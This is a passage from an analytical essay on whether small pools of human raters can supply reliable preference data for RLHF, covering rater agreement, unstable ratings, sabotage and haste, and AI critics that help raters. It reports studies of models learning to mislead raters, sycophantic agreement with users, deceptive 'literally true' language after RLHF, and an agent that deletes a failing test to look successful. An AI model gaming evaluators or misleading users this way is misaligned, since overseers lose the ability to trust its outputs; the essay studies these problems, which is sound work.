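where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. It is 0 if raters have no lasting tastes, and 1 if each always answers in the same way.

If 40 raters make 33,000 judgments, or 825 each, and ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 83.4 and the effective sample is about 400. If the same 40 people made 3.3 million judgments, the effective sample would still be about 400, because it can never exceed the number of raters divided by ρ. But if 400 people shared the original 33,000 judgments, it would rise to about 3,600. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. With ρ at 0.01, the original 40 raters and 33,000 judgments would give an effective sample of about 3,600.

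On the same assumption of 0.1, and with the work evenly divided, HH's 169,352 comparisons give an effective sample of about 1,100. PRISM's 27,172 comparisons give about 10,000 because they come from thirteen times as many people. Dividing the work unevenly reduces the effective sample. WebGPT's 56 raters would give about 550 if they had all done equal shares, but only about 180 if five of them had made half of the comparisons.

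These figures apply to estimates of average opinion, but a reward model must also learn other things, such as what a clear explanation looks like in thousands of different situations. For that, the 825th judgment by the same careful rater may be nearly as useful as the first. To test how much the choice of raters mattered, Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups of about eight, trained reward models on four groups and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, almost as often as for raters whose judgments they had trained on (72.4%).

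That is encouraging for a small pool, though all five groups came from the same hiring process. An average over many choices can also hide an opinion that few people hold. If a developer picks 40 users at random, the chance that none of them holds a view shared by 5% of users is 13% (0.95^40). For a view held by 1% of users, which would be 12 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, the chance is 67%.

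The developer would need 299 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds the 1% view. The pools of 2025 and 2026 are much larger than that. Going from 40 raters to 299 would mainly add the cost of recruiting and training people, since the number of judgments can stay the same. But a single rater with that view would make only about 110 of the 33,000 judgments, which would barely affect the reward model.

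Developers also screen raters rather than picking them at random. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs partly by how often candidates agreed with the researchers, with a rough threshold of 75% agreement on ranking answers and on flagging sensitive text. Screening helps keep out careless raters, but it also makes a project less likely to hire people who disagree with the researchers after careful thought. The chance of missing a minority view was therefore probably higher than the calculation for 40 randomly chosen raters suggests.

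## Whether ratings are consistent and sincere

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often disagree about which is better. In OpenAI's early projects, they disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases. The argument for using a small pool can still hold when raters disagree a good deal, but how much disagreement is acceptable depends on the cause. A rater may have misread an answer or hold a different, settled view. Some raters have no view at all, and a few may not have read the answers.

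Ratings are reliable if repeating a comparison produces the same judgment, whether the same rater repeats it a week later or a second rater does. Reliable ratings can still be wrong. For example, every rater might prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine, and prefer it again a week later.

### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2026

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Their raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the weakest raters compared two summaries from the same model, to about 85%, when the best raters had an easy choice.

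The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the agreement evidently did not come from the test.

Newer figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit on how accurately a model could predict their choices. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests language models' social intelligence, raters chose among four verdicts. All three raters agreed on only 39% of items, which works out to 57% agreement between any two.

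These rates are hard to compare directly because guessing produces more agreement when there are fewer options. The last column of the table shows where each rate falls on a scale from guessing to perfect agreement.

| Task | Options | Two raters agree | Expected from guessing | Distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | 2 | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Research reports (2026) | 2 | 71% | 50% | 43% |
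| Social intelligence (2026) | 4 | 57% | 25% | 42% |
| General requests (2025) | 3 | nearly 80% | 33% | nearly 70% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. If raters rarely choose a tie, two people guessing would agree almost half the time, and the figure would drop to about 60%.

Ties also account for much of the apparent disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a side. They therefore disagreed more about whether a difference mattered than about which answer was better. When two people both picked a side, their agreement was roughly equivalent to matching on 84% of evenly balanced choices.

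### Two explanations for 72% agreement

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that each person, rater or researcher, finds it with probability q and makes mistakes independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 72% when q is about 83%.

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes. Everyone prefers the same answer on 44% of pairs, and lasting tastes divide people evenly on the other 56%. Two people will agree on the first 44% and, because they happen to share a taste, on half of the rest (28%), which again makes 72%.

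A developer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell which of these is happening, and so can't tell whether asking more people about each pair will bring the result closer to the right answer. It will if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but not if it comes from evenly divided tastes, because then there is no right answer.

Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated comparisons to try this. When they replaced a single rater's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Under independent mistakes, the probability that a majority of three is right is

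q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 92%

If disagreements are mistakes, the majority of three is right 92% of the time and a researcher 83%, so they should agree in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78% of cases. If disagreements instead reflect evenly divided tastes, taking the majority should not raise agreement, because the majority on a disputed pair is as likely to fall on one side as the other. The measured 77% is very close to the prediction for mistakes.

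But tastes need not divide people evenly. If 83% of people always prefer one answer in each pair and 17% always prefer the other, the arithmetic is the same as for mistakes.

| Cause of disagreement | Two people agree | Majority of three agrees with a researcher | A person repeats the same choice later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, 17% of the time | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Tastes divided evenly on 56% of pairs | 72% | 72% | 100% |
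| Tastes divided 83 to 17 on every pair | 72% | 78% | 100% |

The rise to 77% is therefore good evidence that most disputes over summaries were lopsided, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

Mistakes could plausibly explain much of the disagreement about summaries. Everyone applied the same written criteria, which put capturing the essence of the post first and style last. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, although some of them may simply have given way. Some pairs still divided people almost evenly. Stiennon and colleagues describe two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One captured the general worry but got a detail wrong, and the other was accurate but missed the point. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

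The cause of disagreement also determines how accurately a reward model can predict raters' choices. If raters split unevenly on the disputed pairs, an evaluator that always predicts the more popular choice will match an individual rater 83% of the time, more often than another rater would. The agreement rate is an upper limit on accuracy only when raters split evenly on those pairs.

Value-laden questions may be closer to that case. If half of a group wants a religious reply to a bereaved user and half wants a secular one, a third or a thirtieth rater will not settle the matter, and discussion may not either. The experts who compared research reports agreed less on the arts and daily life than on law and science, as one would expect if taste mattered more there, though carelessness could produce the same pattern. (Whether such differences follow lasting divisions between groups of people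 is a question for the fourth premise.)

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to separate a rater's mistakes from their tastes is to show them the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

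By the same formula as before, people would repeat 68% of their choices if they gave their own usual answer about 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be 60% or 75%, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale included, rather than to the other answer. Still, settled tastes can't explain why people changed about a third of their choices within three days, even though they were judging answers to their own questions.

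Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two texts were. Their scores were stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed, but they agreed only weakly with each other, especially about similarity of meaning. Each rater seems to have had a steady idea of similarity that the others did not share. Judging similarity is not the same as judging quality, but the result shows that people can be highly consistent individually and still agree little with each other.

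### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Ratings can be divided into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to click on something. A constructed preference is put together on the spot, so different wording or a different moment might have produced the opposite choice. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task or not reading the answer. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings.

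Their first test used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts (20%), the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart. That figure probably overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 pairs also had identical answers, and raters may have had good reason to score different answers differently. Requiring that the same model had written both answers left 44 cases.

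The researchers sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could reasonably see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

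Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other people might sort the borderline cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so their counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Their sorting relied on whether they could imagine a reason for a preference, which made it very likely that inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk would be classed as non-attitudes, as all 18 were.

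Scores may also be less stable than comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that people judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored each one. Some raters gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and others 81%. A person who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 on a later day might still prefer it to the alternative both times.

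The second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in about 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

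The test used seven pairs of prompts, four of which were meant to differ, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. That judgment matters for the reactor prompts. People scored the second one 15 points lower on average, perhaps because "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like an engineering goal than sabotage. It is debatable whether they were reacting superficially to the wording or sensibly reading the intent.

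#### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, though both figures need careful interpretation.

The 13.2 points is the difference between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. They don't explain how they reached 18.6%, though adding the two counts gives 28 out of 150, which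 is almost the same figure.

Many of the verdicts were also easy to change. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 84% in the middle of their intended range of harm, so a small shift in scores could move a prompt across the line at 50.

A more basic problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

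inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random group of that rater's scores

The consistency formula compares a rater's scores for different prompts on the same subject, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues wrote these prompts at different levels of harm, so a careful rater might give 10 to one prompt about self-harm and 90 to another, and would give the same scores next month. The formula would count that rater as less consistent than someone who gave 80 to every prompt that mentioned self-harm. It may be measuring how much people judge by topic, which could also explain why the raters it counted as consistent found more of the prompts harmful.

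#### Whether unstable choices are still useful

Unstable choices can still be useful. If someone picks answer A in 75% of situations, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that weak preference as a score difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same formula also represents the choices of people who have no preference or who respond to something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared first.

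A rater who has no preference and picks at random adds ratings that favour neither answer. These ratings waste money and make the evaluator less decisive without biasing it. A rater who tends to pick the first answer pushes the evaluator in the wrong direction, unless the developer shuffles the order.

Work by Stiennon and colleagues supports keeping unstable ratings. They found that comparisons raters were unsure about still improved the reward model, though they were less useful than the others, and that leaving out raters who agreed less with the researchers did not help. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model and describe the benefit of filtering as an open question. Their results are a good reason to measure consistency, but they provide only weak support for discarding unstable ratings.

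Measuring how consistently each rater scores the same item would be cheap. Repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item project would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater would need at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a useful estimate.

### Random errors and shared errors

Extra raters help only with mistakes that people make independently. If an attractive falsehood misleads 83% of raters about a pair, a majority vote among three raters will be wrong 92% of the time, and a vote among five will be wrong 96% of the time.

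Developers often collect only one rating per pair, so they can't take a majority vote. Instead, the reward model in effect averages the ratings, because it has to fit a single set of scores to thousands of related comparisons. If one rater clicks the wrong note about a barking dog, other people's choices among notes about parking and loud music will mostly outweigh the mistake. This averaging can't correct a bias that all the raters share, such as a weakness for flattery.

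Pooled ratings can be very stable because individual raters' quirks average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, split the ratings at random into two halves, and estimated people's overall preferences from each. The two estimates agreed with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A bias shared by all the raters would have been present in both halves, so this result does not rule one out.

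Stiennon and colleagues describe earlier work on summarization in which raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the trained model copied heavily. The raters thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their own raters with examples, giving them regular feedback and paying them by the hour rather than per comparison.

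### Haste, sabotage and chatbots

Not every rater works under such conditions. Bloomberg interviewed people who reviewed answers from Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, for the contractors Appen and Accenture. Some said they earned as little as $14 an hour and had to work at "breakneck speeds", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In a report by CWA, an American trade union, a rater on Google products at Telus said workers were treated as little more than employee numbers, and one at GlobalLogic felt treated like a robot. The union campaigns for better conditions and has a reason to publish the worst accounts, but these accounts are consistent with what Bloomberg heard.

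None of these reports measured how haste affected the ratings. Hurried raters seem more likely to fall back on similar shortcuts, such as choosing the longer or tidier answer, than to make only random slips. The reward model could average out most random slips, but not the errors that shared shortcuts produce.

Deliberate sabotage may do less damage, though it sounds worse. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Cox does not link the contractor to OpenAI or any other particular employer.

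For a large pool, the arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose that 5% of raters always pick the worse answer and the rest pick the better one 83% of the time. The pool as a whole still picks the better answer 79% of the time, and saboteurs would have to make up about 40% of the pool before the better answer lost its majority. The risk is greater when only a few people supply the ratings. Five raters supplied about half of WebGPT's data, and if one person rates all the letters in Burmese, no other rater's choices can offset that person's.

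Secret use of chatbots is harder to deal with. One contractor told Cox that people were dismissed for it "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. Mercor did not address random or malicious ratings in its statement.

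An internal document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell raters what made them suspicious. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished too fast. Those signs help with written critiques, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and clicks its choice leaves no wording to inspect.

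Checking how often raters agree would not catch one who secretly relies on a chatbot. In the *TaP* study, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. Raters who used chatbots could therefore agree more often than honest ones, and a developer who dismissed people for low agreement would tend to keep the chatbot users.

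## Whether raters can tell good answers from bad ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error that a reviewer ought to catch. A user asks ChatGPT for a short Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. The function checks whether the file's address begins with "/safedir". The code is tidy, and it works in a quick test on a few ordinary files. But it will also open files in a folder called /safedir-private, which it should block, because their addresses begin with "/safedir" too.

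Suppose raters with no programming experience have a few minutes to compare this function with a longer one that doesn't have the flaw. Most would probably agree that the shorter one is better. The third premise, that raters can tell better answers from worse ones, would then fail, and the reward model would learn to score the flawed function higher.

Agreement between raters can't show whether they can tell good answers from bad ones, because they may agree on a wrong answer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had two AI models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The models agreed with each other 89% of the time but matched the reference labels only 70 to 74% of the time. Testing raters' ability requires a better standard than their own judgment, such as a planted error, a question with a known answer, or the verdict of someone with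 much more time.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 people with web access to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, then compared their verdicts with labels from a more careful group of raters. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. The most common verdict on each sentence, from about five people, was right 80.6% of the time. If everyone had made mistakes independently, and at the same rate on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. So on many sentences, most raters either made the same mistake or were guessing.

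### Confident wording hides factual errors

Tone is one source of error that raters share. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examined what overall ratings measure. One group of raters marked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), as one would expect, since a refusal is obvious and a factual error takes research to find.

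Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Raters missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. In the cautious answers they reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

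The researchers knew what they were looking for, and their own labels are not a perfect standard. They found a correlation of 0.68 between quality scores and assertiveness, but this is also hard to interpret because good answers may sound more assured. The reversal on cautious answers is harder to dismiss.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the same weakness in reward models, which still favour long, sycophantic and overconfident answers. It also shows that a simple adjustment inside the reward model can reduce some of these biases without making its other scores worse. Developers can only make that adjustment for a bias somebody has already identified, so it would help with overconfidence in general but not with the particular mistake in the file function.

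Labels can mislead people as much as tone does. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments with and without faulty reasoning. In the control condition, they scored the faulty comments 1.47 points lower. When a label attributed the comments to a human writer, the difference shrank to 0.42. The same label hardly affected GPT-5.2's ratings.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters encourage it. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching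 the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. However, raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A second test used 266 popular misconceptions. Five raters per pair, without internet access, chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. These raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery cannot explain why they sometimes chose the false answer. They seem to have found its explanation convincing.

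The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which learned partly from human comparisons, did worse. It scored the false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had made the false answers unusually persuasive by choosing the best of 4,096 attempts for each, so these figures don't show how an evaluator handles ordinary answers.

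Two papers from November 2026 attribute less of models' sycophancy to raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before the last stage, training on preferences, which often changed it little. In all three families, the four most sycophantic datasets contained examples for the model to imitate rather than comparisons between answers.

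Raters therefore do favor agreement, but this is probably a minor cause of sycophancy in those models. Their preference still counts against the third premise. If raters reliably preferred a correction to a persuasive falsehood, training on their choices should reduce sycophancy, but on most of the tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, that training often made little difference.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

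In the best-known and most disputed experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs before and after training. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story and argued for its answer. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story but had only three minutes to judge the answer. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

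After RLHF, raters approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Task and training signal | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
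| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters did worse after the models were trained than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes on each story both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models produced more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

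In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained without the information it needs can learn only to sound right. When Fluri and colleagues gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

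The critics retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

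The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it does not affect the error rates measured before RLHF. Raters misjudged 41 to 43% of the story answers, where guessing would give 50%, and experienced programmers misjudged 31% of the programs. Those error rates are high enough to make a reward model built on such judgments unreliable.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that answers can win more approval without being more honest. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the paper's Marketplace test, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but deceptive.

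### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues assume that judging is easier than doing. This is plainly true of a note to a neighbour, because anyone can read one in ten seconds and tell whether it is rude.

How well a rater can judge the file function depends heavily on whether they have to find the flaw or only confirm it. Someone who is told about the folder /safedir-private can confirm the flaw within a minute. Finding it unaided requires knowing how checks of this kind usually fail, which is a large part of knowing how to write the function properly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) likewise observe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Raters who compare two answers usually have to find the bugs themselves. Good answers are also harder to judge than bad ones, because one serious flaw is enough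 to reject an answer, but approving it means ruling out every serious flaw.

Judging is easy when everything that matters is visible in a short text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist relabelled 120 TikTok comments that ordinary raters had already checked for hostility to immigrants. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the raters had been unanimous. Paying specialists for work like this would therefore add little.

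Judging even a short text can take skill. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers rated replies to people describing their troubles. No two experts disagreed so much that one called a reply dismissive while the other thought it showed understanding. Some crowd workers disagreed that much, apparently because they missed nuance or paid too little attention to the rest of the conversation.

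Long reports are hard to rate mainly because checking them takes so long. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people checked about 25 single sentences an hour. At that speed, one person would need eight hours to check a report of 200 sentences, and about a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong. A rater with twenty minutes will judge the report on its structure, its tone and perhaps a few claims.

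Raters can miss bugs in code even when they spend most of an hour reviewing it. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT to review code in which other people had planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing a particular code library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

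McAleese and colleagues note that those short pieces of code do not resemble the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. If an agent made 40 changes of that size, reviewing them at the same pace would take 33 hours, and the reviewer would still have to check that the changes worked together. A mistake at step 3 may do no visible harm until step 30. Most raters will look only at the result instead of following the whole job, and an agent that deleted a failing test may then appear to have done as well as one that fixed the fault.

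Raters can tell good answers from bad ones for many chatbot requests, such as when they need to check whether a message is polite or an answer follows the requested format. They are least reliable on long and specialised work, where users are also least able to catch mistakes themselves.

### Specialists and extra time

A developer can hire raters who know the subject, and a security engineer would probably reject the file function at a glance. But experts also disagree about hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts labelling texts agreed with each other 93% of the time when language models agreed on the label, and 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Crowd workers agreed with each other less often than the experts did. The contractors who missed planted bugs also had some expertise, but not in the libraries the code used.

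Careful 50-minute code reviews yield about one-fiftieth as many judgments as one-minute ratings would in the same hours, and specialists' higher wages reduce the number further for a given budget. Fewer raters are also available for each subject, because a cardiologist can't stand in for a tax lawyer.

Giving ordinary raters more practice is cheaper. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters later, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Raters had also slowed from an average of 25 ratings an hour in the first experiment to 13 in the later ones. The gain of nearly 8 points may therefore come partly from practice and partly from taking longer over each sentence. If the gain required the full slowdown, it meant collecting about half as many ratings an hour.

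### Showing raters what an AI critic found

Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so a developer can have an AI model look for flaws and leave the rater to check them. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries of stories and articles. They asked some writers to plant an error that would be hard to notice, then asked other people to list everything wrong with the summary. People found the planted error 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could read eight criticisms written by a model.

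Raters don't seem to have reached the higher figure by accepting every complaint the model made, since the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. Reviews took about as long as before. Raters also became stricter, and their average score for model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on code with planted bugs, and it identified the flaw in the file function. They also ran it on a large sample of ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without criticisms, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.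 Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than it made alone, but more than people working without it. Neither experiment trained a policy on the assisted ratings, so the benefit to the finished system is an assumption. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help raters compare two answers, the judgment that reward models learn from, but found that task harder to work with.

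AI criticism is the easiest remedy to scale. People have to write and grade thousands of criticisms to train the critic, but after that each new criticism takes only computing time. The main drawback is that raters may stop thinking for themselves.

How an AI fact-checker affects raters' accuracy depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of one on 280 sentences it was unsure about. It was right on only 60.5% of them, less often than people working alone. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where it was right. Where it was wrong, they did about as well as without help (64.0% and 61.5%).

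The researchers got their best result by accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the remaining 15% of sentences to people who saw the evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. It also saved most of the human work, but only because the fact-checker replaced the raters on the other 85%. Once the raters had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

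Trials from 2026 had similarly mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two leading answers to questions the model was unsure about. Their scores rose 17 points where the model was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases that a court may decide because one side never responded. Reviewers with AI assistance accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from the assistance than they lost.

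Another approach is to have two models argue opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help. The debate group started about 10 points below the single-adviser group, so it finished only 9 points ahead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain of 7 points on claims about COVID-19. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments at once, with no further exchange, and found that this neither helped nor harmed them. Debate also doubles the reading, which matters if a rater has only a few minutes.

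Better critics may make over-reliance worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which AI advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A developer's critic would presumably be right much more than half the time, and raters would have good reason to trust it.

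Trusting a critic is a particular problem when every rater uses the same one. A hundred unaided programmers will overlook different bugs, and a reward model can average out some of their mistakes. If all hundred rely on one critic that misses the bug involving folders with similar names, they will all approve the file function. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. A developer could reduce the risk by using several unrelated critics and having some raters work without help, though those raters would be slower and less accurate.

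## Whether a few raters can stand for all users

The fourth premise is that the raters' choice between two answers can stand for the users' choice. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their widowed mother into a care home. Answer A treats this as a personal decision and discusses costs, distance and waiting lists. Answer B says that children who can look after a parent at home should do so, and suggests ways to make that easier. Both answers are polite and neither contains a factual error, but a rater who reads them carefully and understands both can still choose the one the user would have rejected.

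### What the raters are for

A developer may not need to assume that a few raters can stand for all users. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases that its staff have no time to consider. When raters compare two responses, they choose the one they think the company would want. A small pool that resembles the staff more than the users is not a flaw on this view, and Coyne would expect a developer to end up with such a pool.

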